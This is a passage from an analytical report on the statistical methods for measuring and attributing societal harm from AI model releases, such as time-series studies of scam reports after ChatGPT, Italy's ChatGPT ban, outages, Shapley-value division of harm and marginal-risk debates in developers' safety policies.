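FTX, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges, collapsed in November 2022, less than three weeks before ChatGPT's release. *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report*, by the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis, includes $8.7 billion in claims against FTX in its total for crypto crime in 2022. By comparison, TRM Labs estimated that crypto fraud schemes of all kinds took in about $9 billion that year. The collapse could have raised the number of reports on Chainabuse. Customers may have reported FTX itself, frightened investors may have begun to see fraud in other failing projects, and scammers may have targeted people who had lost money by promising to recover it for a fee. Gomez and colleagues found that, on another reporting site, these recovery scams had the highest median loss of any scam type, at $1,700.

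None of this would explain the jump on AbuseIPDB, which has little to do with cryptocurrency.

Luu and Samuel re-estimated both series with a statistical model that accounts for autocorrelation, the tendency of each week's count to resemble the previous week's. For Chainabuse, they also controlled for the price of Bitcoin, since a rising price attracts newcomers and criminals.

| | First estimate (95% interval) | After the checks (95% interval) |
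|---|---|---|
| AbuseIPDB, jump | 1,120,000 (625,000 to 1,610,000) | 1,120,000 (518,000 to 1,720,000) |
| Chainabuse, jump | 722 (416 to 1,028) | 700 (58 to 1,342) |
| Chainabuse, extra growth per week | 10.2 (0.3 to 20.1) | 13.6 (−10.2 to 37.4) |

Both jumps are still statistically significant after the checks. But the Chainabuse jump could be anything from 58 to 1,342 reports a week, and the growth after it is no longer distinguishable from zero. Luu and Samuel still describe a "sustained rise" in crypto scams, though the second model does not really support that description.

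Allowing for autocorrelation matters because similar neighbouring weeks contain less information than independent ones. Luu and Samuel estimated an autocorrelation of about 0.6 for AbuseIPDB, which makes the 95 weeks of data about as informative as roughly 24 independent weeks for estimating an average. All four main AbuseIPDB coefficients were exactly the same after this adjustment as in the first model, which is puzzling because this kind of adjustment normally shifts them a little. The software may have stopped too close to its starting values.

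Controlling for Bitcoin's price addresses one alternative explanation, that scam reports followed the price. The control would capture the effect of FTX's collapse only to the extent that this effect tracked the price, and customers with money trapped in a bankrupt exchange had a reason to file reports regardless of the price. It also doesn't adjust for the new reporting site Chainabuse, which did not open because of the price. Luu and Samuel do warn that observational data often miss confounders and that readers should interpret causality with caution.

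Their study supports only the first of the four claims about harm and AI, and only in part. People filed more reports in the months after ChatGPT's release than the earlier trend predicted, but the study contains no evidence of how many of the reported attacks involved AI. On the underground forums that Hughes and colleagues studied, beginners got little help from chatbots.

### Placebo dates and control series

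A simple placebo test would have made the AbuseIPDB result much more informative. In this test, the analyst reruns the same regression with a placebo date in place of the real release date. If the regression shows a jump in July as large as the one in November, large jumps are common in this series, and the November jump is little evidence that the release had an effect.

Luu and Samuel's published coefficients could reflect a rise that came before ChatGPT's release. Suppose reports on AbuseIPDB were flat at 4.16 million a week, rose by 1.64 million in a single step four weeks before the release, and then stayed flat. A regression with 30 November as the release date would give almost exactly the same coefficients.

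| | Published estimate | Invented series with a step four weeks earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly change before the release | +14,110 | +15,700 |
| Jump at the release | +1,120,000 | +1,120,000 |
| Difference in weekly change afterwards | −16,670 | −15,700 |

The rise may not have begun in early November, but the coefficients alone can't be used to tell whether it began after the release or before it, when ChatGPT could not have been the cause. The weekly counts could show this. So could a placebo date in early November, which would give a bigger jump than the true date if the step came before the release. The agreement between two independent databases is also weaker evidence that the rise followed the release, because the regression estimates a jump at whatever date the analyst enters. Two series that both rose at some point in late 2022 would both appear to jump on 30 November.

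A control series helps account for unmeasured confounders. It is a second count that is subject to the same reporting habits, seasons and news events as the first, but that the model should not affect. It can come from a different group of people or, as *Methodological progress note interrupted time series* explains for hospital research, from a different outcome in the same group. For ChatGPT and crypto scams, one candidate is clipper malware, which waits for someone to copy a wallet address and replaces it with the thief's, because it doesn't require the weeks of conversation with the victim that a romance scam does.

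Suppose weekly reports of romance scams rise from 400 to 600 after a release, while reports of clipper malware, the control, rise from 300 to 480. Without the control, the effect looks like 200 reports a week. But the difference between the two series grew only from 100 to 120, which suggests that the effect is 20 and that something affecting both series, such as the reporting website becoming better known, caused the rest. The comparison needs reliable categories, and victims often choose the wrong one. Gomez and colleagues built a classifier that uses a language model to sort reports by their text, and about 92% of the labels it assigned were right.

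Manca, Mackay and Lewsey (2026), in *Are We in Control?*, tested several ways of adding a control by simulating data with a known effect and checking how closely each method recovered it. The most robust method was to subtract the control from the main series, as in the example, and then analyse the difference while letting its underlying trend follow a curve. This worked well even when the two series had been drifting apart before the intervention, a problem they found often goes undetected.

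No statistical method can fix a control that the model affects. Criminals might use ChatGPT to write clipper malware too, in which case subtracting the change in clipper malware would remove part of ChatGPT's real effect. An analyst could check whether several controls give similar results, but it is hard to name a type of online crime that a general-purpose model could not help with at all.

### Predicting the delay and fixing the baseline

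Lopez Bernal and colleagues say researchers should decide before looking at the data whether they expect a jump, a change of slope or both, and after what delay. Choosing the pattern afterwards makes them more likely to mistake chance fluctuations for an effect.

Luu and Samuel predicted only that the release would be "associated with an overall increase" in malicious activity. A jump that faded and a jump that kept growing both counted as support, and a slow rise without a jump presumably would have too. They could have predicted something more specific, such as that phishing reports would stay on trend for three months and then grow by 2% a month, while reports of automated password guessing would not change. If password guessing had then jumped first, that would have suggested a cause other than the release.

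The analyst should also choose the baseline before the release, including the date its data start. In the invented series with the new reporting site, a baseline that starts in week 1 produces a false jump of 300 reports a week, while one that starts when the site opens produces no jump. Someone who tries both afterward can pick the answer they prefer, perhaps without noticing. A developer or outside researcher could avoid this by publishing a forecast of the next year's complaints shortly before a major release, along with the equation and planned controls. This takes very little work, but it has to be done before anyone knows whether the model will matter.

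### When releases overlap

ChatGPT's release is probably easier to study this way than any later release will be, because no earlier chatbot had been comparably popular. But OpenAI had been selling access to earlier language models through an API since 2020, and the "after" period in Luu and Samuel's data soon included ChatGPT in Bing, the ChatGPT API and GPT-4. By the summer of 2023, their regression was comparing the combined effect of ChatGPT and these later products to a projection based on data from before any of them were released. A jump in early December could be specific to ChatGPT, but slower growth over the following year could not be attributed to ChatGPT alone.

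An analyst can add later releases to the equation, and *The performance of interrupted time series designs*, a study of school closures during the COVID-19 pandemic, gives the version for two interventions. For models A and B it looks like this:

Y = β0 + β1·time + β2·after A + β3·time since A + β4·after B + β5·time since B + error

Each release adds two coefficients. With ten releases in a year, the analyst would have to estimate 22 coefficients from 52 weekly counts. If models A and B come out in the same week, their columns in the data are identical, so the equation has no unique solution. The analyst could estimate their combined effect but not how much each model contributed.

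The effects of releases a few weeks apart are only slightly easier to separate. Microsoft's Bing announcement and GPT-4's release were five weeks apart. Luu and Samuel had about 48 weeks of data on each side of ChatGPT's release, and their estimate of the jump in weekly AbuseIPDB reports had a standard error of 249,000. With equally noisy data and only five weeks on each side, the standard error would be about 800,000. A jump would then have to exceed roughly 1.6 million reports a week, about a third of the total at the time, before an analyst could tell it from noise. Few people would expect one new model to cause a jump that large when its predecessor is already on the market.

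The release date may also be a poor guide to when people gained access. Developers often release a model to a small group of testers first, then to paying customers, and make it free months later. They also update models without changing the name. *Methodological Considerations for Use of Routine Health Information System Data*, which discusses the same problem for malaria programmes, notes that the method works best for a single intervention that arrives quickly and at a steady intensity. When bed nets reach a country over six months, researchers can treat the roll-out as a separate period or search for the start date that best fits the data, but either choice makes it harder to rule out other causes.

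The amount a model is used would be a better variable than its release date. If a developer published the number of conversations each week, an analyst could check whether harm rose and fell with use. This would distinguish a model that millions adopted from one that almost nobody tried, but it would not separate the model's effects from those of a rival that became popular at the same time.

Lopez Bernal and colleagues also mention checking whether the effect reverses when the intervention is withdrawn. Developers do retire models, but usually after offering a successor that does the same things better, so criminals who depended on the old model would move to the new one. An outage removes a model without a planned replacement, but most outages last a few hours, and fraud victims often do not complain until weeks later.

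## Comparing places and groups with different access to a model

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, while people in France, Austria and Spain could still use it. For the next four weeks, an analyst could compare Italy with these countries, which had the same season and much of the same news. The usual method, difference-in-differences, treats the unaffected place as a control, the role clipper malware played in the earlier fraud example.

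### Subtracting one change from another

In an invented example, country A blocks model X and country B does not. The table shows weekly hospital visits for self-harm.

| | Before the block | After the block | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A (blocks model X) | 500 | 480 | −20 |
| Country B (does not) | 400 | 420 | +20 |

effect of the block = (480 − 500) − (420 − 400) = −40

From country A's figures alone, the block appears to have prevented 20 visits a week. But visits rose by 20 in country B, and if A would have seen the same rise without the block, it would have reached 520, so the estimated effect is 40 fewer visits. If the analyst instead assumes that A would have matched B's percentage rise of 5%, A would have reached 525, and the estimate becomes 45 fewer visits.

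Often no single country resembles the affected one closely enough. Synthetic control replaces country B with a weighted mix of unaffected places, chosen to match the affected place before the change. In this example, an equal mix of countries D and E matches country A exactly, though real data never match exactly.

| | January | February | March | April (block in A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country D | 400 | 440 | 420 | 430 |
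| Country E | 600 | 600 | 600 | 610 |
| Half D, half E | 500 | 520 | 510 | 520 |
| Country A | 500 | 520 | 510 | 480 |

The gap in April is again 40 visits. To judge whether that is large, the analyst can build a similar mix for each country without a block. If gaps of 40 are common among those countries, the gap in country A is weak evidence that the block had an effect.

Both methods assume that the affected place and its comparison would have followed similar trends without the change. An analyst can check whether the trends were similar before the change, but not whether they would have stayed similar. If B's hospitals had started recording self-harm more carefully in April, the estimate of −40 would be wrong.

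These comparisons also assume no spillover, meaning that the change in one place does not affect the other. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) shows how hard this assumption is to meet for ChatGPT. The researchers applied synthetic control to words instead of countries. They combined words with similar histories to estimate how often people would have said the words ChatGPT overuses if OpenAI had never released it. They considered spillover the hardest problem, since ChatGPT might change all language. To limit it, they excluded words close in meaning to the one under study and kept only words that ChatGPT uses about as often as people do. Finding countries that ChatGPT has not affected is much harder than finding such words.

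### What happened when Italy blocked ChatGPT

The economists Kreitmeir and Raschky used Italy's ban on ChatGPT to measure how much programmers relied on it. In the first version of their study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), they reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% for two business days and then recovered. They have since replaced it with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers more than four times as many users and shows no general fall in output.

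| | 2023 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Daily activity of 8,193 users of GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code | The same for 36,358 users |
| Comparison group | Users in Austria and France | Users in Austria, France and Spain |
| Working days after the ban | First two, then the next three | First four |
| Main result | About 50% fewer software releases for two days, among users who listed an organisation | No clear change in overall output |
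| Other results | No clear change in total activity, or among users without an organisation | Less experienced users produced something on more days; experienced users closed fewer issues |

The 50% fall is a narrow finding. On a typical day, only about 24 in 1,000 of these users published a release, which is a finished version of a program that others can download. Roughly 960 of the Italians in the data listed an organisation, so the fall means about 12 fewer people published a release each day. This was the only statistically significant result among the eight estimates for those two days, and its confidence interval runs from a fall of about 10% to one of about 90%.

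In the 2024 version, 23% of users produced something on a given day. The ban changed that share by an estimated +0.6 percentage points, with an interval from −0.9 to +2.1, so a relative fall of more than about 4% across all users is unlikely. Among people who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, whom Kreitmeir and Raschky treat as less experienced, the chance of producing something rose by about 10% for two business days. They suggest that ChatGPT's faulty code had been slowing beginners down, or that ChatGPT had been distracting them.

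Some of these results depend on the choice of equation. The main equation gives Italy and the comparison countries separate trend lines, which are hard to estimate from eight days of data. Without those lines, overall output rises by a statistically significant 5%, and the overall fall in closed issues (reported problems that someone marks as resolved) nearly disappears. The result for less experienced users hardly changes.

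Meanwhile, many Italians were looking for a way round the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky used a synthetic control built from other EU countries to estimate the rise in Italian Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide the country a user is in. On Google's index of relative interest, searches were 52 points higher than expected on the first working day and averaged 21 points higher over the week. These points are not percentages of all searches. The number of people using Tor bridges, unlisted entry points to an anonymous network, was about 10% higher over the week. Ordinary Tor use barely changed, perhaps because it is easier for websites to block.

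The ban had a clearer effect on financial analysts. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues compared analysts in Italy with analysts abroad who covered the same Italian companies, and found that those in Italy issued fewer forecasts. This comparison is better controlled than one between whole countries, because news about a company reaches both groups. A block may also be harder to get around at banks, since many employers forbid VPNs on work devices.

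### What a leaky ban measures

If people can get around a ban within days, a study of the ban measures only the effect of a brief inconvenience. How they get around it also matters for attribution. People who reach ChatGPT through a VPN still have access to it, while the behaviour of those who switch to another model helps show what would have happened without ChatGPT.

Suppose 100 fraudsters in a country use model X when the government blocks it. Fifty keep using it through a VPN, 40 switch to a rival model and ten stop committing fraud. Fraud by this group falls by 10%. But only 50 people lost access to model X, and ten of them stopped, so the effect of losing it is closer to 20%, if the VPN users would have behaved like the rest. Researchers can learn almost nothing from the ban about the effect of AI as a whole, because 40 of those 50 people still used a rival model.

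A short ban can also make a model look more important than it is, because some of the ten who gave up might have found a replacement by the following month. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also runs on OpenAI's technology, remained available in Italy throughout the ban, but a programmer who had never needed it might have taken a week to set it up.

### Fraud crosses borders more easily than self-harm

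Nobody appears to have used Italy's ChatGPT ban to study fraud, and it would have been a poor test because scammers could still use the model from abroad. For example, OpenAI caught romance scammers working from Cambodia, whose victims did not need access to ChatGPT. The ban would not have stopped such a group from writing to people in Milan in April 2023.

The comparison can show no effect even when a ban works. Suppose scammers in country A target people in A and B equally, and a ban in A prevents 40 scams a week. Reports then fall by 20 a week in each country, so difference-in-differences estimates an effect of zero. The method would work if agencies counted scams by the scammer's location, but victims usually don't know this, and the FBI's complaint data mainly record where victims live. Cyberattacks have the same problem.

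The method suits self-harm better than fraud because the person using the chatbot and the person harmed are usually the same. If one country blocks a chatbot, any effect on its users should show up in that country's hospital and death records. Spillover is still possible, for instance when a widely reported death affects vulnerable people elsewhere, but it is a smaller problem. The main difficulty is that deaths are rare, so four weeks of data from one country would reveal only a very large effect.

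Researchers can also compare people instead of places, although people choose whether to use a chatbot. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compares the language of Reddit users before and after they took up AI companions with that of three control groups. Expressions of depression rose by 15% relative to a non-AI group and by 3% relative to users of other language models. Relative to users of digital assistants, expressions of depression showed no clear change and expressions of anxiety fell by 20%. Someone could therefore cite this study as evidence of harm or of benefit, depending on which control group they picked. Difference-in-differences removes lasting differences between people, such as a tendency to be lonely, but it can't remove the effect of a bad month that led someone to download a companion app.

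### Two precedents from social media

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college until it became available to the public in September 2006. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, collected its arrival dates at 775 American colleges and matched them with 17 rounds of a national student health survey. They compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with changes at colleges that had not.

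An index of poor mental health rose by 0.085 standard deviations after Facebook arrived at a college, equivalent to depression rising from 25 to about 27 students in every hundred. The effect was strongest among students whose age, sex and other fixed characteristics made mental illness more likely, and it grew with length of access. Mental health at colleges that got Facebook early might have been changing differently anyway, so Braghieri and colleagues checked that the result held when they allowed each group of colleges its own linear trend. They also compared students at the same college, in the same survey round, who had had access for different lengths of time.

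They also estimate that Facebook's introduction accounts for about 24% of the increase in severe depression among college students over two decades. Few published figures come closer to attributing a trend in harm to one product. The estimate is much less certain than the 0.085 figure, because it extends an effect from 2004–2006 over many later years, which they say requires relatively strong assumptions. The early site was also quite different from later versions. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out that it had no feed of content and no general photo sharing.

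A second precedent is *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2019), which studied 3,335 attacks and other incidents directed at refugees in 4,466 German municipalities over 111 weeks. In weeks when the Facebook page of the far-right party AfD had many posts about refugees, attacks rose more in places where many people used that page. This could simply reflect local hostility to refugees, so Müller and Schwarz also looked at what happened there during 313 cases of a municipality having a severe internet outage in a given week, and during eight large Facebook outages across Germany.

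In addition to the usual comparisons between weeks with many and few posts and between places with many and few users, they tested whether the gap between those places changed during an outage. The gap disappeared during both kinds of outage. Attacks per refugee were about 70% lower than average in places with a severe internet outage. The approach assumes that outages affect attacks only by keeping people off social media. In support of this, outages made no difference in areas with high general internet use once the analysis allowed for Facebook use.

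The 70% figure is less solid than it sounds. An average municipality had 0.0067 attacks a week, so 313 municipality-weeks of outage would normally contain about two attacks. Müller and Schwarz repeated the analysis with a broader measure that covers more than 1,200 municipality-weeks, but those would normally contain only about eight attacks. They also placed 313 false outages at random, 500 times, to see how often chance alone would produce such a result. The Facebook outages avoid this problem because each covered the whole country, but there were only eight of them. Müller and Schwarz (2021) still relied on both kinds of outage in the journal version.

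Both studies had conditions that are hard to find for AI models.

| | Facebook at US colleges | Outages in Germany | A general-purpose AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did access differ between places? | Yes, over two and a half years | Yes, for a day or more at a time | Rarely, and often only for weeks |
| Could people switch to something similar? | There were few close substitutes | Not during an internet outage | Yes, usually within minutes |
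| Did anyone know how much people in each place used it? | Roughly, from the arrival date | Roughly, from users' public profiles | Only the developer, and only on some routes |
| Was the harm recorded by place and date? | Yes, in the survey | Yes, by location and week | Self-harm often is; fraud only by the victim's location |

Comparing countries that have ChatGPT with countries that never had it would not help much. Kreitmeir and Raschky list China, Eritrea, Iran and North Korea among the countries without access, and few people would expect trends in fraud or suicide there to parallel Italy's.

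### When access to a single model changes

Some people still sometimes lose or gain access to one model while others don't. No study appears to have used such a change to estimate a general-purpose model's effect on fraud, cyberattacks or suicides. The closest studies measure other outcomes or concern companion apps.

*Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) examines major ChatGPT outages. Trading on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% below average during eight of them between February and August 2023, according to Singapore Management University, where two of the three researchers work. An outage of a few hours is long enough to study because stock exchanges record every trade as it happens. But if model X contributes to 5% of a harm that agencies count weekly and goes down for four hours, that week's count would fall by only about 0.1%, even if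 no one switched to another model. Hourly counts of messages to a crisis line would be a better outcome to study than yearly deaths.

Outages don't come at random either. In early 2026, Claude's disruptions clustered around surges in demand and new releases, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, so an analyst might be comparing unusually busy hours with ordinary ones. Sometimes the alternatives also fail, as when ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all had outages at the same time on 3 September 2026, according to OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026). Such an event comes closer than anything else to showing a world without chatbots, though it can't isolate the effect of one model. CXO Advisory, an investment research site, describes a study of stock returns that separates outages at one provider from outages at several. The same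 split would be useful in studies of harm.

**Age limits.** Since 25 November 2025, Character.AI, an app for chatting with AI characters, has barred minors from open-ended conversations with them. A researcher could compare 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds before and after that date, which would keep country, season and news the same. But teenagers can easily sign up with a false age, as *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) notes, or move to a different app. Losing access could also hurt some of them. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), one user objects that many teenagers use these apps for comfort and to get through hard moments. If self-harm among 17-year-olds stayed level, the limit might have had no effect, or it might have protected some of them and hurt others.

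**Withdrawn features and models.** In early 2023, Italy's data protection authority barred Replika, a companion app, from using Italians' personal data, and the company responded by restricting sexual roleplay. Complaints of sexual harassment by the chatbot then fell significantly in reviews on Google's app store, according to *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025). *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) treats the same change as a natural experiment on users' mental health. The share of posts about mental health on Replika's Reddit forum rose from 0.13% to 0.65%, which *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) cites as causal evidence.

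The update therefore reduced one harm and apparently caused another. The rise is large, but it was measured as a share of forum posts, and upset users had a new reason to post, so it may overstate the harm. Comparing users who lost the feature with users who kept it would have helped to settle this, but Replika removed it worldwide rather than only in Italy.

OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o, a model many users had become attached to, temporarily split users into those with access and those without. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in August 2025 and then, after protests, temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users. Free users are a natural but flawed comparison group, because the people most attached to GPT-4o had the most reason to pay. The model's release offers only a before-and-after comparison. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) reports that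 posts about emotional engagement on the r/ChatGPT forum began to rise in May 2024, shortly after the release.

The cleanest study of a staggered launch is *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, by Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025). In 2023 the petition website Change.org added a writing tool built on an OpenAI model. It fully launched the tool in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before it did so in Australia. The researchers confirmed the launch dates with the company, registered their analysis in advance and checked that the countries had been on similar trends before the launch. They excluded a 26-week trial period because they did not know which users had the tool.

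In the countries that had the tool, people used it for more than half of the petitions during the eleven weeks. The median petition grew by 49%, and independent raters found petitions written with access to the tool more persuasive. But the share that received a comment within 30 days did not rise; the estimated change was −2.5 percentage points, with an interval from −6.4 to +1.3. This fits Lukošiūtė and Swanda's view that writing is not what limits phishers, though petitions and scams succeed for different reasons.

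This design still had a weakness, because Australia was the only main comparison country and it held a national referendum during those eleven weeks. Corpus and colleagues got consistent results from a synthetic control that added New Zealand and India. People in both Australia and the United States could already use ChatGPT in another browser tab, but this didn't undermine the comparison because the researchers wanted only the effect of building a tool into the site. Researchers studying fraud would not have that advantage. If a developer delayed its next model in a few randomly chosen countries, researchers would have a similar comparison for self-harm, although people there would still have the previous model and other developers' models.

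## Dividing an increase in harm among several models

Even a perfect measurement of AI's total effect would not determine how much one model contributed, because a model's effect depends on which other models people can use. Suppose a scam has 100 victims a year when scammers have no AI models. It would have 130 if only model A were available, 130 if only model B were available, and 135 if both were.

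Together, models A and B add 35 victims. Removing only A would lower the total by 5, but introducing A in a country with neither model would add 30. The same is true of B. The reductions from removing each model separately sum to 10 victims, which leaves 25 of the 35 unexplained, while the increases from introducing each model alone sum to 60, which is 25 too many.

Removing A would save few victims because scammers can switch to another model. Suppose they use A to reach 20 victims whom they could not reach without AI, and that without A, 80% of this activity would move to a model that works 90% as well. Removing A would then save 20 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9), or 5.6 victims. Better safeguards in A would have a similarly limited effect, since people also switch models when A refuses.

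### Which number answers which question

The Shapley value, a 1953 method from game theory, divides the total harm among the models into shares that add up to that total. Each model's share is the harm it adds when the models are introduced one at a time, averaged over every possible order. Model A adds 30 victims if it is introduced first and 5 if it is second, so its Shapley value is 17.5. Model B's is also 17.5, and together they make 35.

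For n models, with v(S) as the harm that a set of models S adds, the value for model i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of models in the set. According to *Explaining the "Why"* (2026), this is the only additive division with four properties. The parts sum to the whole, a model that never adds anything gets zero, and two models that always add the same amount get equal parts. If there are two kinds of harm, a model's part of the combined harm also equals the sum of its parts of each.

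| Question | Victims | Who needs the answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many fewer victims would there be if A disappeared and B stayed? | 5 | A's developer, when deciding on a release that will not affect B |
| How many victims would A add if there were no other model? | 30 | The first developer to release such a model |
| How many victims do A and B add together? | 35 | A regulator whose rule would bind both developers |
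| How can the 35 be divided so that the parts add up? | 17.5 each | A court or regulator dividing compensation or a levy |

The right number for a release decision depends on how competitors would react. If B's developer would hold B back until A is released, releasing A leads to 35 more victims, because B follows. A regulator may also need the smallest number. If B's weights are already public and the regulator can only restrict A, even the strictest restriction prevents only 5 people from becoming victims.

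A study that compares harm before and after each release would divide the increase in yet another way. If A came out first, the count would rise from 100 to 130 after its release and to 135 after B's, so the study would attribute 30 victims to A and 5 to B. The two models are equally useful to scammers, so the difference comes only from the order of release.

Calculating a Shapley value requires knowing the harm under every combination of models. Flood researchers can simulate every combination of the causes they study. *AutoCF* (2026), a system for simulating floods with three drivers, runs all eight combinations and can therefore divide the number of flooded buildings exactly among the drivers. Ten AI models would have 1,024 combinations, but only one can be observed at a time. An analyst would have to estimate the harm under the others from assumptions about how people would substitute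 one model for another.

The division also depends on what counts as a separate model. Suppose someone republishes B under a new name, and the copy adds no harm as long as the original is available. There are still 135 victims, but with three models in the calculation, A's part falls from 17.5 to 13.3, while B and its copy together get 21.7. Anyone using Shapley values to set a levy would first have to decide whether a copy counts as a new model.

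### Marginal risk and its baseline

Much of the debate about releasing model weights concerns the number 5. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define the marginal risk of models with public weights as the extent to which they increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or older technology, such as web search. They set out six steps for estimating it:

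1. Name the threat and the people behind it.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. Most had described something a model could do without comparing it to what people could already do. In the first of two worked examples, they judged the marginal risk of finding software flaws automatically to be low, since attackers had long had other tools for this. In the second, they judged the marginal risk of fake sexual images of real people to be considerable, because someone can adapt an open image model to a particular person and share the adapted model with people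 who could never have made such a picture in Photoshop. Their conclusion about software flaws dates from February 2024 and no longer holds up well, because Google has since reported that criminals had a previously unknown flaw that AI had probably helped them find.

The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) described a high-level consensus that the risks of openness should be judged in marginal terms. People agreed much less about the baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) had already noted that it was unclear whether the baseline should include competitors' models or a company's own earlier ones. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers' safety policies were inconsistent on this. In the invented country, the release of B adds 30 victims against a pre-AI baseline and 5 against a baseline that includes A, so a developer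 could make the same release look one-sixth as harmful by choosing the second baseline.

Because nobody can recall published model weights, some argue for relying more on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to that of existing technology, and others for relying on it less. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that OpenAI emphasized marginal risk more than in earlier releases when it prepared to publish the weights of its gpt-oss models. OpenAI tested them against closed models and three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues instead that a developer must not justify one open release by comparing it with the last, since each release permanently raises the baseline for the next.

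If every new model raises harm by 4% over what the existing models already cause, each developer can fairly call its own addition small, but the increases compound, and after 20 releases harm has more than doubled. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic. It also mentions a principle from European transport regulation, under which a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The comparison with transport is not close, because a new train usually replaces an old one, whereas a new AI model is usually added to the models people already have.

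Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open models, shares the concern about compounding. Its *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written with the safety organisation Concordia AI, recommends comparing each release with existing tools and periodically reviewing whether the cumulative trend calls for a stricter threshold. It remains unclear how much more risk open-weight models pose than closed ones, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

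### "They would have used another model"

Any developer can argue that if its model had refused, the criminal would have used another company's. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that in October 2025, the safety policies of at least six companies left room for some version of this argument. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because the extra risk would be "small". OpenAI's policy had a similar clause, but it also required the company to confirm rigorously that this had happened, announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

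Meta's policy went furthest, setting its critical threshold at models without which a catastrophic scenario "would not occur". If two companies each release a model capable of enabling the same attack, neither model meets that threshold, even though the attack would be impossible if neither company had released its model.

The plea has some force. In OpenAI's logs, ChatGPT refused to help one user with a smear campaign, and the user apparently went ahead without it. A company that accepts expensive safeguards while its rivals do not may lose customers without making anyone safer. Anthropic made this argument in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which no longer commits it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers do. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set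 the pace.

Williams and colleagues reply that full substitution requires conditions that may not hold. The criminal has to know that the other model can help and be able to switch easily, which is harder if the alternative is an open model that he must run himself. Using both models together must also give him no advantage. Some criminals do combine models, such as the group that pooled Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. If A and B together produced 180 victims instead of 135, removing A would spare 50 people, more than A would harm on its own. Developers also know too little about each other's models to check these conditions reliably.

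The defence that people would have come to the same harm without a particular model is weakest when those harmed are the model's own users. A lonely person who gets dangerous advice from one company's chatbot may not have been looking for it and might not have found it elsewhere. Williams and colleagues expect this kind of harm to grow with the number of people exposed, so a second careless chatbot harms additional people.

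The forum post *marginal risk is bs* rejects the idea of marginal risk, using the example of a laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic. The example is a good reply to a company that excuses its own risk by pointing to its competitors, but it isn't an objection to marginal risk itself. If a second laboratory has equally poor security, the chance of at least one pandemic in a month is 1.99%, and closing either laboratory would cut it by 0.99 percentage points. Each laboratory's marginal risk is almost as large as it would be alone, because a leak from one doesn't substitute for a leak from the other.

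Even where substitution is nearly complete, two developers can each argue that the other's model would have served the same purpose. Each is right that its own model added only 5 victims, but that leaves 25 of the 35 for which neither is held responsible. The argument works for each developer separately but not for both at once, which gives regulators a reason to look at all 35. Anthropic's current policy partly reflects this. If industry-wide risk is high and the company relies partly on an argument about marginal risk to go ahead, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. When the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve. These procedural checks don't limit how much total risk the company may accept.

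### Sharing out the harm from a modified model

An open-weight derivative involves several parties. The original developer publishes the weights, someone removes the safeguards, a website hosts the new version, and a criminal downloads it. Tse and colleagues stress that once a professional team has published an unsafe version, low-skilled users don't need to modify anything themselves. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update to the January report, notes that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

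Suppose a gang defrauds 100 people without AI and 140 with a modified model. Without any one of the other three parties in the chain, the gang would have had no usable model, so each of them could be held responsible for all 40 extra victims. The Shapley value divides the 40 equally among the four parties, including the gang, so each is assigned 10. The gang is also responsible for the 100 people it would have defrauded anyway.

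These shares change if someone in the chain is easy to replace. Here is the same division of the extra 40 victims when other websites host the same file, or when other people publish equally unsafe versions.

| | One modifier, one host | One modifier, two hosts | Very many modifiers and hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | 10 | 12 | about 20 |
| Modifiers, together | 10 | 12 | about 0 |
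| Hosts, together | 10 | 4 | about 0 |
| Gang | 10 | 12 | about 20 |

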